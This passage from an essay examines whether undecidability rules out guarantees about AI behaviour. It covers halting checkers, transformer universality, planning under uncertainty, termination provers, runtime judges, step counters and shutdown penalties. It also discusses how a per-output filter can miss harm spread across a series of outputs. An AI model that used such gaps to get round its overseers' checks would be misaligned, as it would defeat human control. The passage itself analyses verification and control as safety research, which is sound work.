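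He concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it does. That doesn't follow, as we can see from a simple rule for rewriting a program `p`:

```
successor of p, given order n:
    run p on n
    if the receipt has a version number: add 1 to it
    otherwise: loop for ever
```

This rule is disruptive because it ruins any program that fills its orders without putting a version number on the receipt. If we start with a counting machine that fills every order and prints "version 1" on each receipt, its successor prints "version 2", the next prints "version 3", and so on. The behaviour changes with every version, but a short proof by induction shows that every version fills every order. The theorem is about a method that would work for all programs under the rule, and here we needed a proof for only one program.

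Gumbau Mezquita's argument about tests is stronger. He proves that if a scheme accepts any machine that performs faultlessly on a finite sample of its behaviour, it can accept an unreliable one. Suppose that inspectors test a machine on orders of up to 10 clips, and raise the limit by one each time the machine is rewritten. At each stage, the machine could fill every order they test and fail on every larger one. It would pass every test without ever being reliable. But a verifier that reads the code can establish more than a sample of behaviour can.

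He also argues that having one AI supervise another doesn't help, because an adequate supervisor would have to be a general, self-modifying AI and would need a supervisor of its own. He overlooks the difference between finding a proof and checking one. A proof checker can be short and unchanging, however complicated the machine that the proofs are about, and the machine itself could do the difficult work of finding them.

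Still, some self-modifying machines may well be hard cases. One candidate is an AI that searches through ever longer programs and replaces itself with whichever does best on some test, with no other restriction. To show that nobody can guarantee its behaviour, a defender of the argument would have to prove that no set of axioms we have good reason to accept can prove or disprove the specific statement "this machine, with this rule for rewriting itself, keeps to its task". Showing that the statement is difficult, or that nobody has proved it yet, would not be enough. Kirby and Paris proved a comparable result when they showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, but stronger axioms can prove it.

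To extend the conclusion to all advanced AI, the defender would also have to show that any restriction strict enough to allow a proof would leave the machine unable to do what we want. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem doesn't apply if the rule permits only a small, fixed set of safe changes, and says that this restriction reduces the machine's capacity to improve. He classes a system that has stopped changing its behaviour as "narrow", but this is a matter of definition and doesn't show whether a machine with restricted rewriting could develop vaccines or run a power grid. He also writes that his result doesn't imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

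### The same argument in reverse

If a guarantee required a general method, the same reasoning would also show that nobody can guarantee that an AI will fail at its task, abandon it, or stop before it has turned all the available metal into paperclips. No method can tell, for every program, whether it will *fail* to complete its task, because such a method would also reveal which programs succeed. In the version about harm, the reasoning would show that nobody can guarantee that an AI will do harm.

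So the argument supports neither the hope that the theorems will make a single-minded machine like Bostrom's fail nor the claim that such a machine is bound to run out of control. If it worked, it would remove the grounds for both predictions. Pérez-Acle writes that his own theorems do not imply that deployed agents fail, and do not give a probability of harm.

The symmetry disappears for proofs about particular machines, and which side is at a disadvantage depends on the question. If the question is whether a machine will fill a single order, the pessimist may be right but unable to prove it, since a proof is certain to exist only if the run finishes. If the question is whether the machine will obey a rule against melting down clips, the optimist may be right but unable to prove it. If the question is whether it will fill every order that anyone could place, either side may be in that position.

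A missing proof also has no effect on what the machine does. A paperclip machine could, on receiving an order for *n* clips, first work through Goodstein's sequence starting from *n* and make the clips when the sequence reaches 0. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that this machine would fill every order. Given enough time and memory, the machine would fill them all, although even an order for four clips would take an extremely long time.

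## Whether finite machines and deadlines escape the limit

Any real machine would wear out before it could fill that order for four clips. Turing's machines have unlimited tape and time, whereas a real computer has a fixed amount of memory and someone eventually switches it off. One objection to the discussion so far is therefore that the halting problem is decidable for real machines, even if it is undecidable for Turing's.

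### Counting configurations

The objection is correct. Suppose a machine has *m* bits of memory, counting everything that can affect its next step. Each bit is 0 or 1, so the machine has at most 2ᵐ configurations. With 3 bits there are eight, from 000 to 111. If a 3-bit machine takes no input while it runs, then after eight steps it has either stopped or repeated a configuration. If it has repeated one, it will go through the same steps forever. So a checker can determine whether any such *m*-bit machine stops by running it for 2ᵐ steps. Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns finite structures of every size at once.

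A camera complicates this a little, because the machine may return to the same configuration and see a different picture. But we can list all the configurations, note which ones could follow each, and trace the possible paths. This also comes to an end, because the list is finite. Pérez-Acle used graph algorithms to sort all 2,744 three-state models of a certain simple kind, and found that 1,850 keep the safe shut and 894 open it.

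Halting is decidable for a laptop, but nobody could ever carry out this method of deciding it, because 2ᵐ is too large. Even with *m* = 300, enough memory to store 37 letters of plain text, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, configurations. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, would need 2 × 10⁷² seconds to run through them, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits, so its number of configurations has more than 41 billion digits.

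### A limit of T steps

These numbers only rule out running the machine and waiting. A checker might do better by reading the code. For example, a machine that counts up from 0 in 300 bits and stops when every bit is 1 would take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, yet a reader can tell from its rules that it will stop. Pérez-Acle proved that no checker can find such a shortcut every time.

His theorem is about what a program does within a deadline, its first T steps, where T is a number we choose. "Does it open the safe within T steps?" is decidable for the same reason as "does it stop within 1,000 steps?". "Does it answer every request?" also needs a limit on the number of requests, so that we can test them all. With these limits, every requirement he considers is decidable, but a checker that is always right must take roughly T steps on at least one program.

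The proof uses a relative of `contrary`:

```
defiant(T):
    verdict = checker(defiant, T)
    if verdict is "opens the safe within T steps":
        stop
    else:
        open_safe()
```

As before, the program does the opposite of what the checker predicts, but now it has only T steps. If T is a million and the checker needs a thousand steps, the program has plenty of time left to make either verdict false. The checker can be right only if it is so slow that the program reaches its limit before the checker finishes. The safe then stays shut for all T steps, so "does not open the safe" is correct, but the checker has taken about T steps to reach that verdict.

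"Roughly" is needed because running a checker inside another program takes longer than running it alone. If the slowdown is tenfold, the checker may need only about a tenth of T. Pérez-Acle assumes that the slowdown is modest and that a program can obtain its own code, as it can on ordinary computers. The defiant program is also short, and raising the limit from a thousand steps to a trillion adds only nine digits.

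With T set to 2ᵐ, the theorem applies to finite machines. A program with *m* bits of memory that has not opened the safe after 2ᵐ steps never will. So a checker that is right about all such programs needs roughly 2ᵐ steps for at least one of them. It also needs about as much memory as the programs it checks, because otherwise one of them could contain the checker and do the opposite of what it predicts.

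Pérez-Acle tested this on eight checkers, at eight limits T from 8 to 1,024 steps. He generated a defiant program for each checker at each limit. The checker that simulated the program for the full T steps was right all eight times, but took T + 1 steps. The other seven were wrong every time. One simulated the program for half the limit, so when the limit was 1,024 it finished after 513 steps, and the program opened the safe at step 515. Another stopped after √T steps, and a third searched the code for the instruction that opens the safe. Of the remaining four, one always answered yes, one always answered no, one flipped a coin, and one based its answer on the program's length. Even the coin-flipping checker failed every time, presumably because the experiment was deterministic and the program could reproduce the flip.

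The proof already implies the result of this test, so the test adds no support to the theorem. It does show that defiant programs are easy to produce once you have the checker's code. The ones in this test were a few hundred characters long, whatever the limit.

As a result, a checker that inspects programs in advance must sometimes be wrong or give no verdict if it is faster on every program than running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden action if the program attempts it. Practical checkers with resource limits accept sometimes giving no verdict. Using a randomised checker doesn't remove the original limit either. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker with no deadline that was right with a probability of at least two thirds on every program could be turned into one that is always right, which is impossible.

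A deadline also limits what the verdict guarantees. A program that keeps the safe shut for an hour may open it a second later. This doesn't matter if the operators are certain to switch the machine off after an hour, but then the guarantee depends on the switch as well as the checker.

### Language models and their memory

It is not obvious whether current AI systems count as finite machines. A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for each possible next token from the tokens in its *context window*, which has a fixed maximum length. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network that relates the tokens in the window to one another. If the numbers inside the model have a fixed precision and the system always picks the most likely token, we could in principle replace the model with a finite table that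 lists the next token for every text that fits in the window.

What such a system can compute therefore depends on how it handles text that no longer fits in its window. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, compared several methods with the same model, window and precision, and the results differed sharply.

| What the system does with long text | Computing power | Can one checker tell, for every such system and input, whether it stops? |
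|---|---|---|
| Replaces earlier text with a short summary | At most that of a machine with a fixed amount of memory | Yes |
| Removes the first token and adds one at the end | That of a machine with memory in proportion to its input | Yes |
| Removes the first token and adds one or two at the end | Universal | No |
| Reads and writes unlimited external memory | Universal | No |

A summarising system cannot check whether two texts of any length are identical, because its summary can hold only a limited amount. If a system removes one token for each token it adds, the text never becomes longer than the input. Letting the system sometimes add a second token allows the text to grow without limit, which is enough to make the system universal.

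No checker can decide, for every system in the second row, whether it answers *every* request, although we can decide whether it stops on any one input by counting configurations. This is because such a system can run the earlier program `answer_a`, which answers every request exactly when another program `p` never stops. On request *n*, `answer_a` runs `p` for *n* steps. If the user writes the request as *n* strokes, those steps need memory only in proportion to the length of the request, which the system has.

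Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that a real model can do the work in the third row. They translated a small universal Turing machine into 2,027 rules. Each rule reads the first two symbols of a string, adds one or two symbols to the end, and deletes the first symbol. Copying the first symbol to the end rotates the string, so the system can reach any part of its memory, though it may have to rotate past other symbols first. They then wrote a single prompt for Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 and checked that the model applied all 2,027 rules correctly.

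They concluded that the prompted model is a general-purpose computer. The conclusion requires that the string can be unlimited in length, that the model always gives the same output for the same input, and that it sometimes outputs a second token. The model itself only has to reproduce a table of 2,027 rules, and the string provides the unlimited memory.

Many earlier papers claimed that transformers are universal without any such arrangement. Cui and colleagues found that most of the proofs in those papers use a different model for each input length, with a longer window or more precise numbers. Such proofs show how large a model must be for a given task, but a deployed model has a fixed size.

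A single model may not be universal even if its context window has no limit. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a fixed transformer with fixed precision cannot correctly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes out its reasoning first. As the text grows, the codes that mark each token's position begin to repeat, and some of the numbers the model uses to weigh tokens round to zero. Even with unlimited precision, changing one token in a very long text has almost no effect on the output, so the model cannot keep a fixed margin of confidence in the right answer. Whether such a model could be universal without that margin is an open question.

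Qiao and colleagues then gave the model a memory and a loop. In each round, one transformer decides whether to stop, another carries out a single step, and simple tools copy the result into memory. For every Turing machine, some agent of this kind gives the same output whenever the machine stops. The precision the agent needs depends on the machine it imitates and doesn't grow with the input, but its memory has to grow as the run gets longer.

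They also tested three language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. On the longest expressions, the models were right 18 to 35 percentage points more often when run as agents than when answering in one go. This is evidence that the loop makes long calculations more reliable, but it cannot be evidence of universality, which concerns inputs of every length. The agents also made mistakes, whereas the theorem is about an agent that gets every step right.

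An agent that keeps notes in files, or writes and runs its own Python code, is universal if we treat its storage as unlimited. If we count its actual disk size, it is a finite machine with far too many configurations to run through. The choice of description makes little practical difference, because a general checker is either impossible or far too slow. But the agent's builders can choose whether to connect the same model to a short summary or to an unlimited memory, and they can limit the number of rounds.

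### A small world without a deadline

So far, questions about what a finite machine does on a given input have all been decidable, but this changes when an agent has to plan under uncertainty. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) considered an agent that knows the probable effects of its actions but cannot fully observe its situation. Researchers call this planning problem a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. They proved that if plans may be of any length, no algorithm can determine for every such problem whether some plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability, such as 50%.

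If the paperclip machine's camera breaks, the machine can't see which situation it is in. Suppose there are seven possible situations, such as a jammed cutter, an empty spool or a full box, and six buttons, each of which moves the machine from one situation to another with known probabilities. A plan is then just a sequence of buttons. Planning can be undecidable even with so few situations and buttons. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) constructs an example of this size in which everything is fixed except the probabilities of the starting situations. No method can determine, for every choice of those probabilities, whether some sequence of buttons ends in the desired situation with a probability above one in seven.

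Counting configurations doesn't help because the agent has to keep track of probabilities. There may be only seven situations, but 100% can be divided among them in infinitely many ways. If each press of a button halves the probability of a jam, the agent's estimate goes from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and never returns to an earlier value.

### How a coin can check a calculation

The proof reduces the halting problem to planning. Anne Condon and Richard Lipton sketched it in 1989, and Rote (2024) sets it out step by step in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*. It starts from a *two-counter machine*, which has a finite set of rules and two counters. The machine can raise or lower each counter by 1 and test whether a counter is zero. Such machines can do anything a Turing machine can, so whether they halt is undecidable.

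We now design a world in which the way to reach the goal is to spell out, one symbol per action, the complete record of a run in which the counter machine halts. The record gives the rule in use and the values of both counters at each step, with a counter value of 10 written as ten strokes. The world has to check this record using only finitely many situations. It can easily check that the record starts and ends properly and that the rules follow in the right order, but it can't directly compare two counter values, because they can be larger than any number it can store.

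It compares them by flipping coins. Suppose the two values should be equal but are 10 and 22. One side, Different, flips its first coin 20 times, twice for every stroke in the first value, and its second coin 44 times, twice for every stroke in the second value. The other side, Same, flips each of its two coins 32 times, once for every stroke in the two values combined. A side wins if one of its coins comes up heads every time and neither of the other side's coins does. This happens very rarely, but it is much more likely for Different, whose first coin has about a one in a million chance of coming up heads every time. The chance that either of Same's coins does so is about one in two billion. If the two values are equal, all four coins are flipped the same number of times, and the sides are equally likely to win.

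The world also counts the strokes modulo 12, which takes only a little memory, so it detects any difference that is not a multiple of 12. Any difference it misses is at least 12, which makes Different at least 2,048 times as likely to win as Same.

A record contains many pairs of values to compare. The verdict is "correct" if Same wins every comparison and "incorrect" if Different wins every comparison, and there is no verdict otherwise. The two verdicts are equally likely for a genuine record, but "incorrect" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct" for a false one. Verdicts are extremely rare, so the agent has to repeat the whole record many times. It reaches the goal if it gets a "correct" before its tenth "incorrect".

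If the counter machine halts, repeating the genuine record often enough reaches the goal with a probability of over 99%, because ten "incorrect" verdicts in a row are as unlikely as ten tails in a row. If the machine never halts, there is no genuine record, and every plan fails with a probability of at least 99%. So anyone who could tell whether some plan has a better than even chance of success could solve the halting problem. Estimating the best possible chance to within ten percentage points would also be enough, because that chance is either over 99% or at most 1%. The successful plans are extremely long. Rote estimates that a halting run of only ten steps would need about 8 × 10⁶⁰ repetitions.

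Madani and colleagues extended the result to several other goals, including avoiding a bad state. The result does not make any particular plan unpredictable, because we can calculate the chance that a finite sequence of buttons will succeed by multiplying and adding probabilities. If some plan has a better than even chance, we will find it by checking all plans in order of length, so the question is confirmable. But a paperclip machine that does not start until it has found such a plan may search for ever if there is none.

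### What a deadline or a better view changes

With a fixed number of steps, the question becomes decidable. If the blind machine may press at most 20 buttons, a program can compare all of its roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ possible plans by calculating each one's probability of success. If the machine can observe something, a plan must also specify what to do after each possible series of observations, but the number of plans is still finite. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computing the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* that planning over a fixed number of steps is still among the hardest problems that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory. A decidable planning problem may therefore be no easier to solve in practice than the problem of the 300-bit machine.

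Letting the agent see more can help even without a deadline. If the agent always knows its situation, a program can quickly calculate the best probability of reaching the goal. The question is also decidable if the agent, whatever situation it is in, has some chance of learning exactly which one it is, according to *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026). Fijalkow and colleagues found another class of problems in which a program can approximate the best probability as closely as we like. In these, the agent may start out uncertain, but once it knows its situation, it can always work out the next one from its action and what it observes.

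Decidability also depends on the threshold. An algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some plan reaches the goal with a probability of exactly 1. It only has to track which situations are possible, not how probable they are, and seven situations can form only 127 non-empty sets. But no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether plans can bring the probability as close to 1 as we like, as *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) notes. A machine may therefore be able to establish that no plan is certain to succeed, even though no general method can determine whether there are plans with a 99% chance, a 99.9% chance and so on.

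## Proving that a particular machine will finish

Turing, whose theorem rules out a general method, also showed how to prove that a particular program does its job and stops. He did so in *Checking a large routine* (1949), a talk he gave in Cambridge on 24 June at the opening conference for the EDSAC, an early computer. According to Wiedijk's *A large routine* (2016), the talk contains the main ideas behind today's best approach to verifying programs. People seem not to have appreciated it at the time. Douglas Hartree objected at the conference to Turing calling his proof inductive, and the published text contained copying errors that F. L. Morris and C. B. Jones corrected only in 1984.

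Turing's program calculates *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, using only addition. He drew it as a flow chart. This text version follows Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, which verifies the program with a proof tool called Why3:

```
r = 0
u = 1
while r < n:
    v = u
    s = 1
    while s <= r:
        u = u + v
        s = s + 1
    r = r + 1
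return u
```

Each pass through the outer loop multiplies `u` by `r + 1`. The inner loop does this by adding the old value of `u`, stored in `v`, to `u` `r` times. For example, when `r` is 3 and `u` is 6, the inner loop adds 6 three times, so `u` becomes 24.

If the program stops, its answer will be right. The variable `u` equals *r*! whenever the outer loop begins a pass, and the loop ends when `r` reaches *n*, so `u` is then *n*!.

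We still have to show that the program stops. The inner loop runs only while `s` is at most `r`, so `r - s` is at least 0 at the start of every pass, and each pass lowers it by 1. A whole number cannot keep falling without going below 0, so the inner loop ends. Each pass of the outer loop lowers `n - r` by 1, so the outer loop ends for the same reason.

Computer scientists call such a quantity a *ranking function*. It assigns each state of the program a value that falls each time the loop runs and cannot fall forever. We can check this by reading the code, and one argument covers every *n*.

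### Thirty-two clips

For the counting machine, the ranking function is `32 - made`. It starts at 32 and falls by 1 with each pass, and the loop runs only while it is above 0, so there are exactly 32 passes. The proof that the machine will finish also needs some assumptions about the world outside the code:

- The wire and the power never run out.
- Every call of `make_clip()` ends. If the cutter jams and the call never returns, the machine stays in the same pass for ever.
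- Every call produces a good clip. Otherwise the machine still stops, but with fewer than 32 good clips.
- Nothing else changes `made`.

A real cutter sometimes spoils a clip, so we might prefer a machine that counts only its successes:

```
while made < 32:
    if try_clip():
        made = made + 1
stop
```

Now `32 - made` doesn't fall when an attempt fails. If the cutter could fail any number of times in a row, we could not prove that the machine will stop, because the cutter might fail forever. If we assume the cutter fails at most 10 times in total, we can use the sum of `32 - made` and the number of failures still to come. This sum starts at 42 at most and falls with every attempt.

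We could instead assume that each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success. The machine could still fail forever, but the probability of that is zero. `32 - made` falls by an average of 0.9 per attempt, so the machine needs about 36 attempts on average.

Finally, suppose that the spool holds wire for 40 attempts and the machine stops when it is empty. The amount of wire left is then a ranking function, so the machine is certain to stop, but the chance that it makes 32 good clips before it stops is only about 98%.

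### When whole numbers are not enough

Some programs always stop but have no ranking function whose values are whole numbers. Suppose a machine works through a stack of order forms, each of which can be for any number of clips. Let *f* be the number of forms left in the stack and *c* the number of clips still to make for the current order. At each step the machine makes a clip, which lowers *c* by 1. If the order is complete, it instead takes the next form, which lowers *f* by 1 but sets *c* to the number on that form, however large.

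Suppose some whole number calculated from *f* and *c* fell at every step, and that it was 1,000 with one form left and no clips to make. The last form might require 5,000 clips, and a whole number that starts at 1,000 can't fall 5,000 times. A higher starting value wouldn't help, because the form could require more clips than that.

The ordinals that Gentzen used solve this problem. We give each state the value ω·*f* + *c*, where *f* is the number of forms left and *c* is the number of clips still to be made. If the machine has two forms left and no clips to make, and takes a form that asks for a million clips, the value falls from ω·2 to ω + 1,000,000, because ω·2 is larger than ω plus any finite number. Every step lowers the value, and ordinals can't decrease for ever, so the machine stops, however large the orders are.

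### The Collatz program

This short program takes a positive whole number *n*:

```
while n != 1:
    if n is even: n = n / 2
    else: n = 3 * n + 1
stop
```

Starting from 7, the program goes to 22, 11, 34 and 17, and it reaches 1 after 16 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The Collatz conjecture is that the program stops for every starting number. Pérez-Acle counts it as an open problem, like Goldbach's conjecture. *n* itself is not a ranking function, because it rises whenever it is odd and above 1, and nobody knows of a quantity that works.

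One candidate for a ranking function is the number of steps the program still has to run. If the conjecture is true, this number falls by 1 at every step. But proving that it is a ranking function requires proving that it is finite for every *n*, which is the conjecture itself. We need a quantity that we can prove falls at every step without already knowing that the program stops.

### How a program can look for the proof

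A *termination prover* is a program that looks for such quantities. Like the sound checkers described earlier, it returns "unknown" when it can't reach a verdict.

For simple loops, the prover can assume a form for the ranking function and solve for the unknown numbers in it. With the counting machine, it might try *a* × `made` + *b*. Whenever `made` is below 32, this expression must be at least 0, and it must fall by at least 1 when `made` goes up by 1. The second condition requires *a* to be −1 or less. If *a* is −1, the first condition requires *b* to be at least 31, and choosing 32 gives the ranking function we found by hand.

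These conditions have to hold in every state the loop can be in, and there may be infinitely many. A theorem called Farkas's lemma turns them into a finite list of linear inequalities, which standard methods solve quickly. Ben-Amram, in *Ranking Functions for Linear-Constraint Loops*, notes that several researchers discovered this method independently. The method works for loops whose conditions and steps are all linear, meaning they never multiply one variable by another. If the search fails, the loop may still stop for a reason that a linear function can't express.

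Larger programs usually need several quantities. With the order-form machine, a prover might start with *c* and use a second tool to look for a stretch of a run over which *c* does not fall. The tool finds one where the machine takes a new form. If the program could repeat this stretch for ever, that would prove it doesn't always stop. Here it can't, because each repetition uses up a form, so the prover adds *f* as a second quantity and searches again. This search finds nothing, because *f* falls over any part of a run in which the machine takes a form, and *c* falls over any other part.

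Checking single steps is not enough. If two numbers alternate between 1, 2 and 2, 1, one of them falls at every step, but they never stop changing. The check fails over two steps, because both numbers are back where they started. If the check succeeds for stretches of every length, a result in combinatorics called Ramsey's theorem guarantees that the program stops. If the program ran forever, the theorem would imply an endless series of moments between which the same quantity fell every time, which is impossible.

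This method avoids ordinals and lets the prover find each quantity separately. Provers have used it on Windows device drivers of moderate size. They can also prove that a program always eventually releases a lock it has taken, by showing that no run can continue forever while holding the lock.

Provers often return "unknown" because they simplify the program. Many can't handle multiplication, so they treat `x = y * z` as if `x` could take any value. If the simplified program always stops, so does the original, because every run of the original is also a run of the simplified one. But the simplified program may run for ever even when the original can't. Programs that work on linked lists are difficult for a different reason. The prover first has to find a number that decreases as the program runs, such as the length of the remaining list.

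### Scores in 2026

*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the largest comparison of such tools. The competition ran 61 verifiers on 36,402 tasks with C programs. One type of task is to determine whether a program always terminates. A tool earns two points for correctly reporting that the program always terminates, one for correctly reporting that it may not, and none for answering "unknown". The penalty for a wrong answer is much larger than the reward for a correct one.

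The results from SV-COMP (2026) for the top three tools in the termination category look like this:

| Programs | Number of tasks | Maximum score | PROTON | UAutomizer | AProVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole termination category | 2,146 | 3,734 | 3,368 | 2,616 | 2,077 |
| Those that use dynamic memory | 201 | 390 | 352 | 168 | 286 |
| Linux device drivers (separate category) | 215 | 257 | 37 | 201 | Not entered |
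| uthash, a library for looking up data (separate category) | 32 | 64 | 54 | 0 | Not entered |

The scores are in points, so PROTON's 90% of the maximum does not mean it solved 90% of the tasks. The scores also depend heavily on the kind of program. PROTON won the category but got few points for drivers, most of which can run for ever. UAutomizer did well on drivers but got no points for uthash. A company could therefore not infer much from a tool's overall score about how well the tool would check the company's own code.

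Some tools also gave wrong answers. One called Graves-CPA ended the termination category with −994 points, and a score can fall below zero only through penalties for wrong answers. A verdict is therefore more useful if it comes with evidence that a different tool can check. The competition accepts such evidence, called a *witness*, for the verdict that a program can run for ever. In 2026 it had only a demonstration mode for witnesses that a program always stops.

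### AI built from parts that always stop

Termination provers have to work with whatever program they are given. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, instead recommend designing AI systems so that the proof is easy. They start from a finite set of models and operations with a desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property.

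One such property is halting. A layer of a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always finishes, and so does a network of 50 layers. Melo and colleagues then assume a *judge*, a program that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If the input has *L* bits, we could in principle run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and judge every output. For a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, the number of possible inputs has 1,889 digits.

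Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is to run the judge while the AI is working. Whenever the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a fixed one that the judge accepts. For a robot arm, the judge could reject any command that would move the arm past a fence, and the replacement could be "hold still". The proof that only acceptable commands reach the motors is very short, since each is either one the judge accepted or the replacement. It doesn't depend on how the network chooses its commands, but it does require that the network and the judge always halt. Melo and colleagues compare this with Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained to block harmful output from language models. A trained filter works similarly but comes with no proof.

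The filter guarantees a safety property but no liveness property. If the network keeps outputting commands that the judge rejects, the arm will stay still for ever and make no clips. A judge that checks each output separately can also miss harm caused by a series of outputs, like the innocent-looking emails mentioned earlier.

Loops are also a problem, as we saw with agents. A system that adds tokens until the model produces an end marker might never stop, so in practice its builders limit the number of tokens. Some reasoning models are designed to lengthen this loop. For example, s1 suppresses the marker that ends its reasoning and inserts the word "Wait".

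Melo and colleagues propose a step counter for the whole system, or a mechanism inside the model that eventually forces it into a final state. The number of steps left on the counter is a ranking function, so the system is certain to stop. They suggest a limit on the order of 2⁸⁰ steps, which a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would reach in two weeks. They also suggest having about 32 final states, so that specialists could examine each one. A machine that stops because its counter has run out may not have finished its task.

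Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the AI a reason to stop, by subtracting from its reward a penalty that grows with time. They require that the penalty always rises and eventually exceeds any possible reward. These two conditions don't guarantee that the AI will stop. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 100, and the penalty climbs from 100 towards 200, but more and more slowly. The machine can't undo the penalty it has already received, so its choice depends only on what the next step adds. If one more test adds slightly more reward than penalty, the machine will test again, and this can continue for ever. The exponential penalty they give as an example avoids this, because each step adds more penalty than the one before, and eventually more than the machine could gain in reward. Even then, the guarantee assumes that the AI actually maximises its reward minus the penalty, an assumption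 that isn't needed with a counter outside the AI.

Melo and colleagues write that ensuring that a system halts makes its other properties decidable. Decidability also requires a limit on the size of the inputs, as the earlier program `timed` showed.

With both limits, we can in principle check whether the system is aligned, but it may not be. The paper acknowledges this and adds that the same construction could produce a provably misaligned AI. It reports no experiments. Its largest omission is the judge, which would have to capture what people want. The authors deliberately leave that problem to others.

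### Checkers that turn good programs away

A gatekeeper that receives programs from strangers can't insist on how they were designed, but it can refuse any program it doesn't understand. This is the idea behind the checkable list that Pérez-Acle proposed for his gatekeeper. If every submission needs an answer, the question "Is this program on the list?" has to be decidable. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting for ever, it is enough for the question to be confirmable. He describes several systems in use that fit this pattern or change the question:

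- *The Linux eBPF verifier.* eBPF lets users add small programs to the core of the Linux operating system, where a faulty program could do serious damage. The verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones.
- *Ethereum's gas limit.* On the Ethereum blockchain, every step of a program uses up some "gas", and each transaction has a limited supply. The remaining gas is a ranking function for any program at all, so no proof about the particular program is needed. But a transaction that runs out of gas stops without finishing.
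- *Proof-carrying code.* Each program arrives with a proof of its safety, which the gatekeeper only has to check. A safe program without a proof stays outside.

Such a gatekeeper rejects more good programs when its test is crude. Pérez-Acle tested simple machines with a few states, using the rule that a machine may run only if it contains no instruction to open the safe. The rule never admitted an unsafe machine. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five, because larger machines more often contain the instruction without reaching it. More careful methods did much better on a different population, all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language. They settled whether 98.2% of these programs were safe and made no mistakes. Programs this short are easy cases, so the figure doesn't show how often a checker would settle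 the safety of a large AI system.

### Certificates for learned controllers

A *controller* is a program that repeatedly reads a machine's sensors and chooses its next movement. When the controller is a neural network and the movements are partly random, we can't expect to find a quantity that falls at every step, but it can be enough for a quantity to fall on average, as with the cutter that sometimes fails.

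Suppose we want to prove that a machine will reach a goal without first entering a bad state, with a probability of at least *p*. A suitable certificate, which researchers call a *reach-avoid supermartingale*, is a function *V* that gives each state a number and meets four conditions:

1. *V* is never negative.
2. *V* is at most 1 in every state where the machine may start.
3. *V* is at least 1/(1 − *p*) in every bad state.
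4. In every other state outside the goal where *V* is below 1/(1 − *p*), the average value of *V* after the next step is lower than its present value by at least some fixed amount.

This works because *V* behaves like a gambler's money. Someone who starts with £1, never goes into debt and plays only games that lose money on average has at most a 1% chance of ever holding £100. With *p* = 0.99, *V* must reach 100 before the machine can enter a bad state, so the machine has at most a 1% chance of entering one. The machine also cannot run for ever without reaching either the goal or that level, because *V* would keep falling on average by a fixed amount and eventually become negative, which it cannot be. The machine therefore has at least a 99% chance of reaching the goal safely.

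Here is a certificate that we can check by hand. A robot arm is three steps from a tray, its goal, and seven steps from a fence on the other side. Each movement takes it one step towards the tray with 80% probability or one step towards the fence with 20% probability. Let *V* be 1 at the start, double with each step towards the fence and halve with each step towards the tray. After one movement, the average of *V* is 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 times its previous value, so *V* falls on average everywhere between the tray and the fence. At the fence, *V* is 2⁷ = 128. The arm therefore reaches the tray without hitting the fence with a probability of at least 1 − 1/128, or 99.2%.

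The true probability is about 99.994%, so this certificate's bound is conservative. A function that triples instead of doubling also meets the conditions and guarantees a probability of at least 99.95%.

Researchers usually can't write down a suitable *V* for a neural controller, so they train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. A separate program then checks the conditions, and any states where they fail become new training examples. Neither network has to be trustworthy, because the guarantee depends only on the final check.

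The check takes the most computation, since an arm can be in infinitely many positions. One method tests a grid of points and uses a limit on how steeply *V* can change to cover the gaps between them. With 100 points for each quantity that describes the machine, two quantities need 10,000 points, four need 100 million, and ten need 10²⁰. A higher probability also makes the check harder. For *p* = 99.9999%, *V* has to climb from 1 to a million between the start and the nearest bad state, which usually makes *V* steeper, so the grid has to be finer. The method therefore works much better for machines that we can describe with a few numbers than for an AI whose input is video or text.

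### Whether a proof can make AI safe

According to Melo and colleagues, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have argued that provably safe systems are the only viable path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their plan includes contracts with provable terms and hardware that enforces them. Melo and colleagues see their insistence that AI systems halt as a contribution to this plan.

The main objection to such plans is that a proof covers a model of the machine and its surroundings, and the model can be wrong. In the robot example, suppose the floor is slippery and the arm is as likely to move towards the fence as towards the tray. It will then reach the tray safely only 70% of the time. The proof of 99.2% is still valid, but one of its assumptions is false.

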